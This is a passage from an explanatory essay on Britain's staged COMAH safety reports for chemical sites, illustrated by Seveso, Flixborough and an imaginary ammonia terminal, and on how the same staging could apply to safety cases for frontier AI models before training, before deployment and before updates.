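# Staged safety reports for major-hazard sites and for frontier AI models

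## What is a COMAH safety report, and how is a frontier AI model made?

In Great Britain, a company that keeps large stocks of dangerous substances on a site must write a safety report telling the regulator what major accidents could happen there and what it has done to prevent them. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, or COMAH, require this in stages. The company sends one report before building the site and another before starting it up. It must then review the report before any significant change to the site and at least every five years, and revise it where necessary.

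Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are also made in stages. Their developers gather data, run a very large training computation, refine the result, test it, deploy it and keep changing it. Academics, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea of a safety case for such models, a document closely related to the COMAH report. Judging whether a developer could write one before training, another before deployment and a revision before an important update requires some knowledge of both fields, and chemical plants have the longer history.

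### From Seveso to COMAH

At about 12:37 on Saturday 10 July 1976, a bursting disc (a plate that gives way when pressure gets too high) ruptured on a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant near Milan. A white cloud escaped from a roof vent for about 20 minutes and drifted off the site towards Seveso, a town of about 17,000 people. The cloud contained a small amount of TCDD, an extremely toxic dioxin. Many people fell ill, but the dioxin caused no known human deaths, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Williams (1992) reported that almost 2,000 hectares of land were contaminated and more than 70,000 animals died.

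Several of the failings HSE lists were in the plant's design, and a careful reader of the plans might have found them before anyone ran a batch. ICMESA had set the disc to burst at 3.5 bar, based on the compressed air supply. A lower setting would have vented the reactor earlier, at a less dangerous temperature. The disc's manufacturer had recommended a second vessel to catch toxic material, but ICMESA had not fitted one. The company knew about the main heat-releasing reaction in its process, but studies showed that weaker ones could also start a runaway. After the release, the company could not supply information on the chemicals in the cloud.

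The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive on major accident hazards, soon known as the Seveso directive. A second directive replaced it in 1996, and a third followed in 2012 (Umweltbundesamt, *The Seveso Directive*, 2019). The law now covers some 11,000 sites across the European Union (Magenta, *Seveso, 50 years on*, 2026). The European Commission credits its own law with a significant reduction in the risk of major accidents, though its officials also point to the fire at the Lubrizol site in Rouen in 2019 and the explosion at a chemical plant in Leverkusen in 2021.

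Britain has written new regulations after each directive. It had already begun work on major hazards after the Flixborough explosion of 1974, and in December 1984 ministers laid the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations before Parliament. These required the larger chemical and petrochemical installations to send HSE what the minister Peter Bottomley called "a written report, or safety case" in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1984).

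The first COMAH regulations replaced them on 1 April 1999. Under the old rules an operator could simply describe its plant and precautions. Since 1999 it has also had to justify why it took particular measures and explain how they will work. In *Charging into COMAH*, an HSE inspector's account of the first months, Scott (2000) found that operators struggled with this change more than with anything else in the new reports. The current version, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, took effect on 1 June 2015 and implements the third Seveso directive, with the main exception of its rules on land-use planning.

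### Which sites must write a report

COMAH sorts sites by how much dangerous material they hold. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* include a schedule of named substances, most of them with two thresholds. For anhydrous ammonia the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes, so a site with 30 tonnes and nothing else of concern falls outside the regulations, a site with 120 tonnes is a lower-tier establishment, and a site with 200 tonnes or more is an upper-tier establishment. The thresholds vary with the hazard. The upper-tier threshold is 25,000 tonnes for petroleum products, 750 kilograms for phosgene, and 1 kilogram for TCDD, the Seveso dioxin.

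What counts is the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time. Many sites hold several substances, each below its own threshold, and for these the schedule has an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's upper-tier threshold and adds up the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the quantity on site and Q the threshold. If the sum is 1 or more, the site is upper tier. Take a site with 150 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia and 1 tonne of arsenic pentoxide, which has an upper threshold of 2 tonnes. Neither substance would put the site in the upper tier alone, but together they give

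150/200 + 1/2 = 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25

and the operator has to write a safety report. The notes to the 2015 regulations have operators do this sum three times, for dangers to health, for physical dangers such as fire and explosion, and for dangers to the environment. One total of 1 or more is enough. (Ammonia and arsenic pentoxide are both toxic when inhaled, so they belong in the same health sum.) If the upper-tier sums all fall short, the operator repeats the exercise with the lower thresholds to see whether the site is lower tier. Very small stocks, up to 2% of the threshold, drop out of the calculation if they sit where they could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

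Quantity is a rough measure of danger, as the negotiators of the first directive knew. They deliberately used thresholds to limit the directive's scope and avoid overstretching scarce resources. Williams pointed out that a site below the threshold can still have an accident that harms its neighbours. The main advantage of a threshold in tonnes is that an operator can work out its tier before building anything.

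Operators in both tiers must notify the regulator of basic details, write a major accident prevention policy, and take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. In HSE's overview for operators, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the regulator explains that it interprets this phrase proportionately. Operators should reduce risks to people to as low as is reasonably practicable and use the best available technology for risks to the environment. Upper-tier operators have further duties, mainly to prepare a safety report and an emergency plan for the site. Shortly before the 1999 regulations came in, Britton estimated in *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports* that England, Wales and Scotland had about 350 upper-tier sites.

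Operators send the reports to the competent authority, which is two bodies acting together. One is HSE, or the Office for Nuclear Regulation if the site is nuclear. The other is the Environment Agency in England, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency in Scotland, or Natural Resources Wales in Wales. They examine the reports, inspect sites, and must prohibit a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient. Operators pay for the time this takes.

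### What the report is for

Regulation 8 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* gives a safety report five purposes. In plain words, the operator must use it to:

1. show that it has a policy for preventing major accidents and a management system for carrying that policy out, and that both are in effect;
2. show that it has identified the major accidents that could happen and has taken the necessary measures to prevent them and to limit the harm to people and the environment;
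3. show that it has made adequate allowance for safety and reliability in the design, construction, operation and maintenance of any equipment with a bearing on those accidents;
4. show that it has an emergency plan for the site, with enough information in it for the local authority to plan for the area outside;
5. give the competent authority enough information for decisions about what others may build or do nearby.

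To meet these purposes, the operator has to describe the site's surroundings, its processes, its inventory of dangerous substances, and each possible major accident, with its probability or the conditions that could cause it. In such a report, ICMESA would have had to account for the weaker heat-releasing reactions, justify the setting of the bursting disc, explain why there was no catch vessel, and tell the authorities in advance what might come out of the roof. Its managers might not have done this honestly or well, but someone outside the company could have checked the report for gaps.

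According to Scott, assessors look for a clear link between each major hazard and the measures against it, and they judge those measures as the operator presents them on paper. The operator must demonstrate that it has taken all necessary measures, but does not have to demonstrate safe operation. Inspectors check the key points on site later.

### The life of a frontier model

A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training program, rather than a person, adjusts these numbers little by little until the model does well at the task the developer has set.

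Developers first decide how large the model will be, how it will be structured, how much computing power to use and what data to train it on. They and their contractors then collect enormous numbers of examples from across the internet, and clean and filter them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this filtering can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to evidence that the choice of training data greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave.

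The next step is pre-training, the first training run and often the one that uses the most data and computing power. A language model is usually trained to predict the next fragment of text across the whole body of data. By the end it has learned a great deal about language, facts, programming and other subjects, but it is not yet a dependable assistant because it has only been trained to continue text.

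In post-training, developers turn this raw model into something people can use. They train it further on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, for example because code runs or because human raters prefer the reply. They also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international report, notes that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. Much of what the eventual product will be able to do is therefore still undecided when pre-training ends.

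Developers test the model throughout this process, and more intensively towards the end. They assess whether it can help with dangerous tasks such as cyber-attacks or making biological weapons, and they bring in red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour or get around the safeguards.

Then people start to use the model, often beginning with the developer's own staff, who may have it write code or do research. This internal deployment can begin well before the public hears of the model, or continue without any public release. Most companies that release a model keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot take them back.

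Development can continue after release. A company may train the model further, which changes the weights and produces a new model version. It may also keep the same weights but connect the model to a web browser, rewrite its standing instructions, or tighten or loosen the filters that block harmful requests. Two products with identical weights can therefore differ a good deal in what they let a user do.

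These stages often overlap and repeat, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages for the same system.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) took this definition from British defence guidance and applied it to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and with what safeguards.

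Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imagined model with a trillion weights that anyone with a free account can use. The developer aims to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. It makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. As evidence it offers test results, a report from outside red-teamers and expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch purely as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems. The evidence in it comes nowhere near establishing a figure like one in ten million.

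A safety case closely resembles a COMAH safety report. British officials used the two terms almost interchangeably in 1984, and Britton described operators under the later regulations as "presenting a case" that their measures control the risks and will continue to do so. Both place the burden of proof on the company. An operator must demonstrate to the competent authority that it has done what COMAH requires, and a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

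A company has to prove different things in an AI safety case and in a COMAH safety report. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must show that the system is safe enough, and a developer cannot meet this requirement by showing that it ran the best available tests. A COMAH operator has to show that it has taken the necessary measures. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because nobody can decide which measures are necessary without some view of how much risk remains. It still matters for AI, where the measures are new and the remaining risk is hard to estimate.

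Critics argue that a good safety case is very hard to write or review and that a bad one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, but most practitioners consider them effective.

### The proposed match

Applying COMAH's staging to frontier AI means pairing moments in the life of a chemical site with moments in the life of a model.

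| Chemical site | Frontier model | What the developer would prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Pre-training | A safety case before the training run begins, resting mainly on plans |
| Start of operation | Deployment | A fuller safety case before use, covering the model as trained and the way people will use it |
| Modification | Update to weights, tools or safeguards | A revised safety case before any change that could significantly affect the risk |

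The pairing is a hypothesis that rests on three assumptions: that a developer knows enough before pre-training to make a case worth reviewing, that deployment has an identifiable start, and that developers and reviewers can tell which updates matter.

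## What must be shown before construction and before operation, and who can hold the work back?

A company that builds a new upper-tier site in Great Britain has to stop and wait for the regulator twice. Under regulation 9 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, each of its two safety reports must reach the competent authority "within a reasonable period of time" before the work it covers, and the company may not begin that work until it has received the authority's conclusions. Engineers call a moment like this a hold point, because work stops there until someone has met a named condition. (A third hold point covers certain changes to a site's stock of dangerous substances.)

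Regulation 9(3) allows the operator to leave out of the second report anything it has already sent, as long as the information is still valid. An account of how ammonia behaves when it leaks will still be valid after two years of building work, but a map of the neighbouring houses may not be, so the operator has to check the first report for anything that has changed.

### How much an operator has to know before it builds

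The previous law, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* (1999), required much less before construction than before operation. The report sent before construction had to show only that the design and construction would be safe and reliable enough, and had to include only the information relevant to that purpose. Regulation 7(3) excused the operator from providing anything "it would not be reasonable to expect the operator to have" at the time, and regulation 7(2) let it send the report as several documents on different dates. The full list of purposes applied only to the report sent before operation.

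Regulation 9 of the 2015 regulations contains neither allowance. Every safety report must now include the same minimum information, and the five purposes in regulation 8 apply whether or not the site has been built. Read literally, the regulations require an operator that has not started construction to demonstrate that it has put its safety management system into effect and prepared an emergency plan for the site. The operator can do some of this early, such as setting up a management system, but it cannot train staff it has not yet hired.

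In *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, a chapter of its manual for assessors, HSE accepts that the timing of the two reports limits the information available for assessment. It gives assessors different things to look for at each stage, and suggests a rolling programme of submissions where a company builds a site and brings it into use in phases over several years, as often happens with underground gas storage. Something like the old allowance therefore survives as advice to officials, but an operator can rely on that less than on a provision in the law. A law on frontier AI would do better to borrow the 1999 wording, because a developer planning a training run also has to describe something that does not exist yet.

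### Why there is a first stage

Some of the most effective safety measures are available only at the design stage. Engineers call a design inherently safer when it removes or reduces a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. The plant might hold less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a milder one, or run the process at a lower temperature or pressure. A smaller tank, for example, limits how much can escape even if its alarms and valves fail, but changing the tank's size is expensive once the operator has bought it.

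The same is true of layout. HSE tells its assessors that their criterion on plant layout is particularly important in pre-construction reports, because good layout at the design phase can significantly reduce risk. After construction, moving a building means demolishing it, rather than spending an afternoon changing a drawing and then redoing the calculations that depend on it.

The timing also affects what the law requires. To judge whether a risk is as low as is reasonably practicable, an operator weighs the cost of each possible measure against the harm it would prevent. The scales are deliberately tilted towards safety. According to Britton (2003), in *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports*, an operator may reject a measure on grounds of cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As a formula, the operator may leave the measure out only if

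C > k × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and k is a number greater than 1 that represents the tilt.

Suppose, for illustration, that moving a loading bay further from a storage tank would prevent harm worth £400,000 over the life of the site, and that k is 3. The operator must then move the bay unless doing so would cost more than £1.2 million. Before construction, the move costs £100,000, mostly for longer pipes, so the operator must make it. After construction, it costs £4 million, so the operator can lawfully leave the bay where it is, even though the danger to workers is the same. A site can therefore be lawful but more dangerous than it needed to be because nobody raised the problem before it was built.

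### What assessors look for

HSE's manual has nine sets of criteria, covering subjects that include process safety, human factors and emergency response. An assessor marks each criterion as met, not met, not relevant or previously met. The last mark means the assessor doesn't have to repeat an earlier assessment. Similarly, regulation 9(3) means the operator doesn't have to send the same information again.

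In the mechanical chapter, the assessment of a pre-construction report mainly covers three things, all of which are on paper before anyone orders materials. The first is the conceptual design, including evidence that the operator applied inherent safety when choosing between designs. The second is the list of possible major accidents, with the technical measures for keeping dangerous substances inside their tanks and pipes. The third is front-end engineering design, the stage at which engineers specify the major equipment and decide which design codes it must follow.

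The pre-operation report continues from those documents. It should cover significant changes to the original design, what the company learned from detailed engineering, and the procedures for managing the hazards of commissioning, when a crew first starts up the equipment. On a large project with outside contractors, the operator should also describe how it will deal with jobs left unfinished at handover. HSE gives the example of pipework that the contractor has not finished painting, which may look trivial but could weaken the plant in service if nobody attends to it.

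HSE counts it as a significant omission if a safety report does not explain the design standards for the vessels and pipes that hold dangerous substances, or how the operator worked out what might make them leak. If the report shows that the site does not proactively maintain and inspect critical equipment, the assessor may have found a serious deficiency in the site's actual precautions, which can lead to a ban on operation.

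### An ammonia terminal, on paper and in steel

An imaginary company wants to import ammonia through an estuary port. One tank will hold up to 15,000 tonnes, and road tankers will carry the ammonia to customers. The tank's capacity is 75 times the upper-tier threshold for ammonia, so the terminal needs a safety report.

The company first has to decide how to store the ammonia. It can keep the ammonia liquid under pressure at ordinary temperatures, or chill it to about −33 °C, where it stays liquid without added pressure. If a pressurised vessel splits, much of the contents can escape at once as a cloud of vapour and fine droplets. Ammonia spilled from a chilled tank boils off more slowly, which gives people downwind more time to get indoors. The company chooses a chilled tank and explains why in its pre-construction report.

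An assessor might then ask whether the company needs 15,000 tonnes. A smaller tank would make the worst accident smaller but require more frequent deliveries, each with a chance that a hose or coupling fails. Britton discusses a similar trade-off, in which an operator that cuts its stock through just-in-time deliveries may move some of the risk from its neighbours to people who live along the road. The operator has to count that added risk, so far as it controls it. Inherent safety is therefore a reason to consider a smaller tank, and the report should show that the company has compared the risks.

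The layout comes next. HSE expects the operator to consider which equipment could fail catastrophically, whether it would throw fragments, and where they would land. Maintenance crews need access to the equipment, and cranes should not have to lift heavy parts over live plant. In the company's first drawing, the road tankers load 40 metres from the storage tank, with the control room just beyond them. The assessor asks what would happen to the control room staff if a tanker drove off with its hose still attached. The company has no good answer, so it moves the loading bay and the control room apart, which takes some extra pipe.

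The report also has to give the tank's design code, the temperature and pressure the tank must withstand, and the ways in which ammonia could get out. One is a form of cracking that ammonia can cause in steel under stress, so the report has to cover the choice of steel and the plans for inspection. It also has to describe the site's surroundings, including the neighbours. The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), written for the Irish version of COMAH, advises that this description should reflect the conditions expected when the site opens. If the council has approved 300 homes across the water, the company should count the people who will live in them.

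The company does not yet know who will work the night shift, how good the contractor's welding will be, or exactly where it will set the alarms, but it can say how it will decide these things and what standard it will hold itself to.

Two years later the terminal is nearly finished, and it differs from the drawings. The chosen pump was no longer on sale, so the company bought another with a different type of seal. The contractor found an old sewer and routed a pipe around it, closer to the site road. The new homes are already full. In the pre-operation report, the company must describe the new pump and the pipe's new route, and reconsider the accidents that either could cause. It adds the inspection records for the tank, the operating and maintenance procedures, and the emergency plan. It does not need to explain again how ammonia behaves or why it chose a chilled tank.

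Another hazard will last only a few days. The tank starts out warm and full of air, so the crew has to remove the air and then cool the steel slowly, because metal that shrinks unevenly can crack. A report that covered only normal running would miss this operation, the most delicate of the terminal's first year. Under the Irish inspectors' guidance, the second report should describe the arrangements that will be in place on opening day, and the operator must update it before starting if the description is wrong.

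If the company planned to add a second tank five years later, it could ask the authority to agree to a rolling programme. It would send the general description of the terminal once and add a report on each tank when there was a design to examine.

### Are the conclusions a permission?

If the company had refused to move the loading bay and the authority had concluded that the layout was poor, the wording of the British regulations would apparently still have allowed the company to build the terminal. Regulation 9(7) requires the company to wait until it has received the authority's conclusions, but they don't have to be favourable.

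Under regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the authority must either send the operator its conclusions within a reasonable period or, if necessary, prohibit the site from operating. Under regulation 23, it must prohibit operation where the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient", and it may do so where the operator has failed to send a required report on time. The authority serves a notice that gives its reasons and a starting date. The operator must comply but can appeal to an employment tribunal. The notice can cover all or part of the site and can apply to a site that has not yet opened, but regulation 23 does not mention construction.

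The 2015 regulations carried this arrangement over from *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999*, which combined the same wait before construction with a power to prohibit only operation. It makes some sense for chemicals, because an empty ammonia tank cannot poison anyone, and a test of the measures an operator has "taken" is hard to apply to a site where it has taken none. In *Understanding COMAH* (2015), a guide for operators, HSE also emphasises the later stage by promising to assess all new reports, including pre-construction reports, before a site begins to operate.

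In practice, few companies would ignore bad conclusions, because the authority that criticised the drawings will examine the finished terminal and can keep it shut. A lender might well ask to see the authority's letter before financing the project. The authority can also ask for more information before it reaches any conclusions, and the company has to wait, though only for a "reasonable period". Planning law provides another check, since a new site normally needs planning permission and a separate consent to keep hazardous substances there, but these decisions are more about the site's location than the details of the plant.

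None of this fully closes the gap. The threat of a later ban works best against a design so bad that the authority would call the finished site seriously deficient. A poorly placed loading bay may be far less serious. Once the company has built it, moving it costs more, and the company can argue more strongly that moving it is no longer reasonably practicable. The British hold point is therefore weakest against moderate design faults, which an early review is well suited to catching.

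Anyone adapting this model to AI would have to choose between a waiting period and a requirement to get permission. Under a rule worded like regulation 9(7), a developer could start pre-training on the day it received a highly critical letter, and there would be no power to stop the developer until deployment.

### The Irish permission

Ireland has its own COMAH regulations under the same European directive, and there the conclusions do amount to permission. The regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, tells its inspectors that an operator cannot begin construction or operation until the authority has issued a positive conclusion on the safety report.

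Ireland also has fixed time limits. The operator must send the report at least four months before it wants to start, according to the Health and Safety Authority's *COMAH Document Submission and Review Timelines*. The authority then has four months to accept the report or reply with a detailed list of what is missing. If it sends a list, the authority explains to inspectors, the operator gets one chance to supply the missing information, normally within a month, and the authority must accept or reject the report within another two months. After a rejection, the operator has to write a new report and the process starts again.

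A review with one round of questions can take seven months. If an operator sends its report on the last permitted day and has left something out, its builders could be idle for three of those months. The authority tries to avoid this by meeting the operator before it submits the report, and by sending a full list of faults even when it finds a fatal one early. It also asks for the report in no more than two documents, whereas British operators in 1999 could send a series of papers.

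Ireland and Britain also differ in their grounds for refusal. Irish inspectors distinguish a serious deficiency in the site's precautions, which they judge at an inspection, from a serious deficiency of demonstration, in which the report fails to prove its point. A report can fail in this second way if the operator has not identified all the potential major accidents or has modelled them with inappropriate information. That is enough to stop construction, without proof that the finished site would be dangerous. In Britain, the authority has no duty to prohibit anything unless it shows that the measures themselves are seriously deficient.

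The Irish system puts the burden of proof on the operator more firmly than the British one, and everyone knows when an answer is due. It is also harsher, because an operator with a sound design but a badly written report may lose most of a year, whereas a British regulator could keep asking questions. This would be a bigger problem at first for a new technology, because neither side would have much practice in writing or judging these reports.

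### What the first reports were like

Britain's experience suggests that early reports will often be poor. Operators of upper-tier sites had until February 2002 to send their first reports under the 1999 regulations, and by Britton's account the authority initially returned up to 30% of them for more work. Many operators had written similar documents under the earlier rules. Others ran sites outside the traditional chemical industry, such as whisky warehouses, explosives sites and steelworks.

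Britton, who worked at HSE, gives three main reasons for the failures. Many operators described their precautions and asserted that they were sufficient, without connecting them to particular accidents. Others did not explain how they had decided that nothing more was reasonably practicable. Many reports were also too vague, often citing a company standard without saying what it covered or why it was relevant. Britton says the missing argument should answer two questions: "What more can I do? Why am I not doing it?"

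Operators were also reluctant to estimate how many people an accident might kill or injure, because the figures would go on a public register. Assessors needed these estimates to apply benchmarks for tolerable risk. For example, HSE regarded an accident that killed 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 a year.

Britton notes that a returned report meant only that the operator had failed to make its case, not that the site was unsafe. These figures come mostly from sites that were already running, so they provide little direct evidence about pre-construction reports, when operators have less information but more freedom to change the design.

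In one of Britton's examples, a steelworks found four problems while preparing its report. The site handled carbide, which gives off an explosive gas when wet. The ground sloped so that water could collect around the unloading bay and storage silo, and the floor had open gullies. Railway wagons carried snow and ice into the unloading hall, where it melted into puddles. Workers had to unload road deliveries outdoors, even in the rain. The company planned to seal the gullies and rebuild the ground, and was considering removing the snow and perhaps altering the hall so that lorries could unload inside. Someone reviewing the original plans could have spotted the slope and the gullies before the company paid to build them.

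The authority let operators send a report before they had fixed everything, but encouraged them to deal with simple matters first and to include an improvement plan, with dates, for the expensive ones. This was sensible for a site that had been running for decades, but it is harder to justify for a new one, whose operator can wait to open until the work is finished.

Britton thinks the main benefit of the system comes from preparing the report, because the operator has to think through its hazards systematically. The steelworks, for example, found its four problems itself. But this view is a regulator's judgement of its own system, and Britton also warns that reports could become an expensive paper exercise with little effect on how people run a site day to day.

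### How long it takes and who pays

The British regulations give no figure for a "reasonable period". HSE's 2015 guide for operators set the competent authority a standard of 12 months to send its conclusions on a new safety report, and four to six months for a revised one. The owner of the ammonia terminal would be prudent to send its first report a year before construction starts. It could send the second a year before opening, so that the authority read it during construction, but the report would then describe a plant that was still changing. If the owner waits until the plant stops changing, the finished terminal may stand empty while the authority reads the report.

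HSE tries to keep the assessment on paper short so that inspectors can spend more of their time on site.

Operators pay for nearly all of this, on the principle that the company that creates a major hazard, not the taxpayer, should pay to control it. HSE charges £218 an hour for its work under COMAH, so a 500-hour assessment, for example, would cost the operator £109,000. The authority can also bill for outside experts' fees and for the time it spends on extra information it had to request. New operators get free advice before they submit their first report, and any operator can take a disputed invoice to a panel.

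Hourly charging gives operators a reason to write clearly. HSE warned operators in *Charging for COMAH Activities* (2010) that a report's quality partly determines how much effort the regulator spends on it, and therefore the bill. Charging also lets the authority recover the cost of a long assessment, but it does not guarantee that an engineer who understands ammonia tanks will be free to read the report.

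## When must a COMAH safety report be redone?

The ammonia terminal's safety report starts to go out of date soon after the terminal opens. Pumps wear out, experienced staff retire, and new customers want more ammonia than the company had planned to store. The regulator cannot examine every change, so the law has to identify the ones that matter, and it leaves much of that judgement to the operator. A company in Lincolnshire misjudged the importance of a change in 1974.

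### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a highly flammable liquid, flowed through a row of six reactors, each slightly lower than the one before. In late March 1974 staff found a crack about two metres long in the fifth reactor. The managers removed that reactor, joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, and restarted the plant within days.

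The openings on the reactors were 28 inches wide, but the fitters had only 20-inch pipe. They welded lengths of it into a dog-leg, because one reactor sat lower than the other, and attached each end to a bellows, a flexible section that lets pipework expand as it heats. Staff checked that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and that a straight pipe would withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the forces on a bent pipe between two bellows, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left earlier that year, and the company had not yet replaced him.

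The missing calculation was short. The liquid was at about 8.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, and a 28-inch opening has an area of about 0.4 square metres, so the force at each end of the pipe was

F = p × A ≈ 860,000 N/m² × 0.4 m² ≈ 340,000 N

or about the weight of 35 tonnes. In a straight pipe the forces at the two ends would have been in line. In the dog-leg they were offset, so they tended to twist the pipe and push the bellows sideways, which bellows are not built to resist. The scaffolding underneath supported the pipe's weight but did not stop it from twisting.

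The bypass gave way on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped, and the cloud caught fire and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more would have died on a weekday, when the offices were full. The official inquiry blamed the bypass, although some engineers have since disputed how the failure began.

Nypro had treated the bypass as routine pipework. Removing a reactor had slightly reduced the amount of cyclohexane in the plant, so a rule based only on tonnage would not have detected the danger. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* still includes Flixborough among its case studies and lists procedures for plant modifications among the measures that prevent major accidents.

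Chemical companies now call such a procedure management of change. Before anyone alters the plant, a competent person has to work out what the alteration could affect and approve it. The company then updates its drawings, instructions and training to match. Under COMAH, it also has to consider whether the safety report needs to change.

### Changes that have to wait

Under regulation 9 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the operator of a "new establishment" must send a safety report and wait for the authority's conclusions before making any modification that changes the site's inventory of dangerous substances. The operator must do the same before construction and before operation.

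Under regulation 2, a site is "new" if it was built or started operating on or after 1 June 2015. The definition has no end date, so a terminal that opened in July 2015 is still new more than a decade later. An older site becomes new if its operator changes the inventory in a way that brings the site under COMAH or moves it from one tier to the other.

This wait does not apply to "existing" establishments, which are sites that were already under COMAH in May 2015 and have stayed in the same tier. Suppose two companies each want to add a second ammonia tank. One has run an upper-tier terminal since 1990, and the other opened an identical terminal in 2019. The company with the 2019 terminal has to wait for the authority's conclusions, while the other only has to send a revised report in advance, although the added danger is the same.

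The regulations have a third category, "other" establishments, for sites that change tier through no action by the operator, for example because officials have reclassified a substance as more dangerous. These sites have two years to produce their reports and can keep operating in the meantime. HSE's *FAQs by Regulation* explains that they get longer because the change was outside the operator's control.

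The British rule for new establishments, read literally, covers any modification that changes the inventory, even a small change or a reduction. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority gives its inspectors a narrower version, in which an operator needs a positive conclusion before it increases its stock to upper-tier thresholds. The Irish version is easier to apply, but a site already far above the threshold could grow a great deal without triggering it. Ireland deals with that growth through a separate procedure for significant modifications.

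### Changes that only need a report in advance

Regulation 10, *Review of safety reports*, covers most major modifications in Britain. It applies to all upper-tier sites, old and new. The operator must review the report before changing the site, a process, or the nature, form or quantity of its dangerous substances, if the change "could have significant consequences for major accident hazards". The operator must send any revised parts of the report to the authority before making the change.

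The regulation sets no minimum time between sending the revised report and making the change, and it does not require the operator to wait for the authority's response. An operator could apparently make the change the day after sending the revision. The authority can take four to six months to assess a revised report, so the new equipment may be running long before the authority reaches its conclusions. If the authority then wanted to stop the equipment, it would have to use its power to prohibit operation.

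If regulation 10 had been in force in 1974, it would have covered the Flixborough bypass. It is less clear whether the regulation would have helped, because Nypro's managers would first have had to recognise that the bypass was significant, and they had not thought it needed any calculations.

The other triggers in regulation 10 concern events, knowledge and the passage of time.

| What happens | When the operator must act | Does it have to wait for the authority? |
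|---|---|---|
| Inventory change at a "new" establishment | Sends a report a reasonable time before the change | Yes |
| Other modification with possible significant consequences for major accident hazards | Reviews the report before the change and sends any revision in advance | No stated wait |
| Change to the safety management system with possible significant consequences | Reviews after the change and sends any revision without delay | No |
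| Major accident at the site | Reviews afterwards and sends any revision without delay | No |
| New facts or technical knowledge about safety, including lessons from accidents and near misses | Reviews when the knowledge justifies it and sends any revision without delay | No |
| Better methods of assessing hazards | Reviews when they justify it and sends any revision without delay | No |
| Five years without a review under the regulation | Reviews by the deadline and sends any revision without delay | No |

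The law is stricter about changes to equipment than about changes to staffing. An operator must review its safety report before replacing a major vessel, but it can hand maintenance to a contractor first and review the report afterwards, even if the contractor's staff are new to the plant.

If an operator reviews its safety report and finds it still correct, it must tell the authority so in writing but does not have to produce a new report. According to a paper by an HSE principal inspector (Beals, 2004, *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8*), the 1999 regulations required this notice only after a five-year review. The authority therefore could not tell whether an operator that sent nothing after a change had reviewed the change and found no problem, or had not reviewed it at all. The 2015 regulations extended the duty to every review.

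### How an operator decides what is significant

Under the 1999 regulations, the competent authority asked whether a change altered the nature of the major accident risks, so that the operator had to change its precautions to keep those risks as low as reasonably practicable. Stoker, a safety consultant, quotes this test in *COMAH* (2009) and explains that the answer depends on how far the change introduces a new major accident hazard, alters the risk from an existing one, or affects the measures for controlling an accident.

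Ireland has a set procedure for making the same judgement. Under the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance on 'Significant Modifications' Under the COMAH Regulations* (2023), the operator first compares the worst effects of an accident before and after the change, without counting any extra safeguards it plans to add. If the danger zone would grow, or an accident would harm more people or harm them more severely, the operator must do a detailed analysis. If not, it records the change and keeps its initial analysis for three years in case an inspector asks for it.

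A new pump in an area that already has several pumps would normally need only an entry in the operator's records. Changing the contents of a tank may need much more, as one of the authority's fictitious examples shows. An operator wants to replace one toxic liquid with another in the same tank. The chance of a major leak stays at 1.1 in 10,000 a year, and the volume that could spill hardly changes. At a point ten metres from the wall around the tank, the new liquid would produce a lower concentration of vapour than the old one, but it is more poisonous, so it would kill 8.5% of the people exposed there instead of 3%. For someone who was always at that spot, the yearly risk of death is

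before: 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.03 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁶
after: 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.085 = 9.35 × 10⁻⁶

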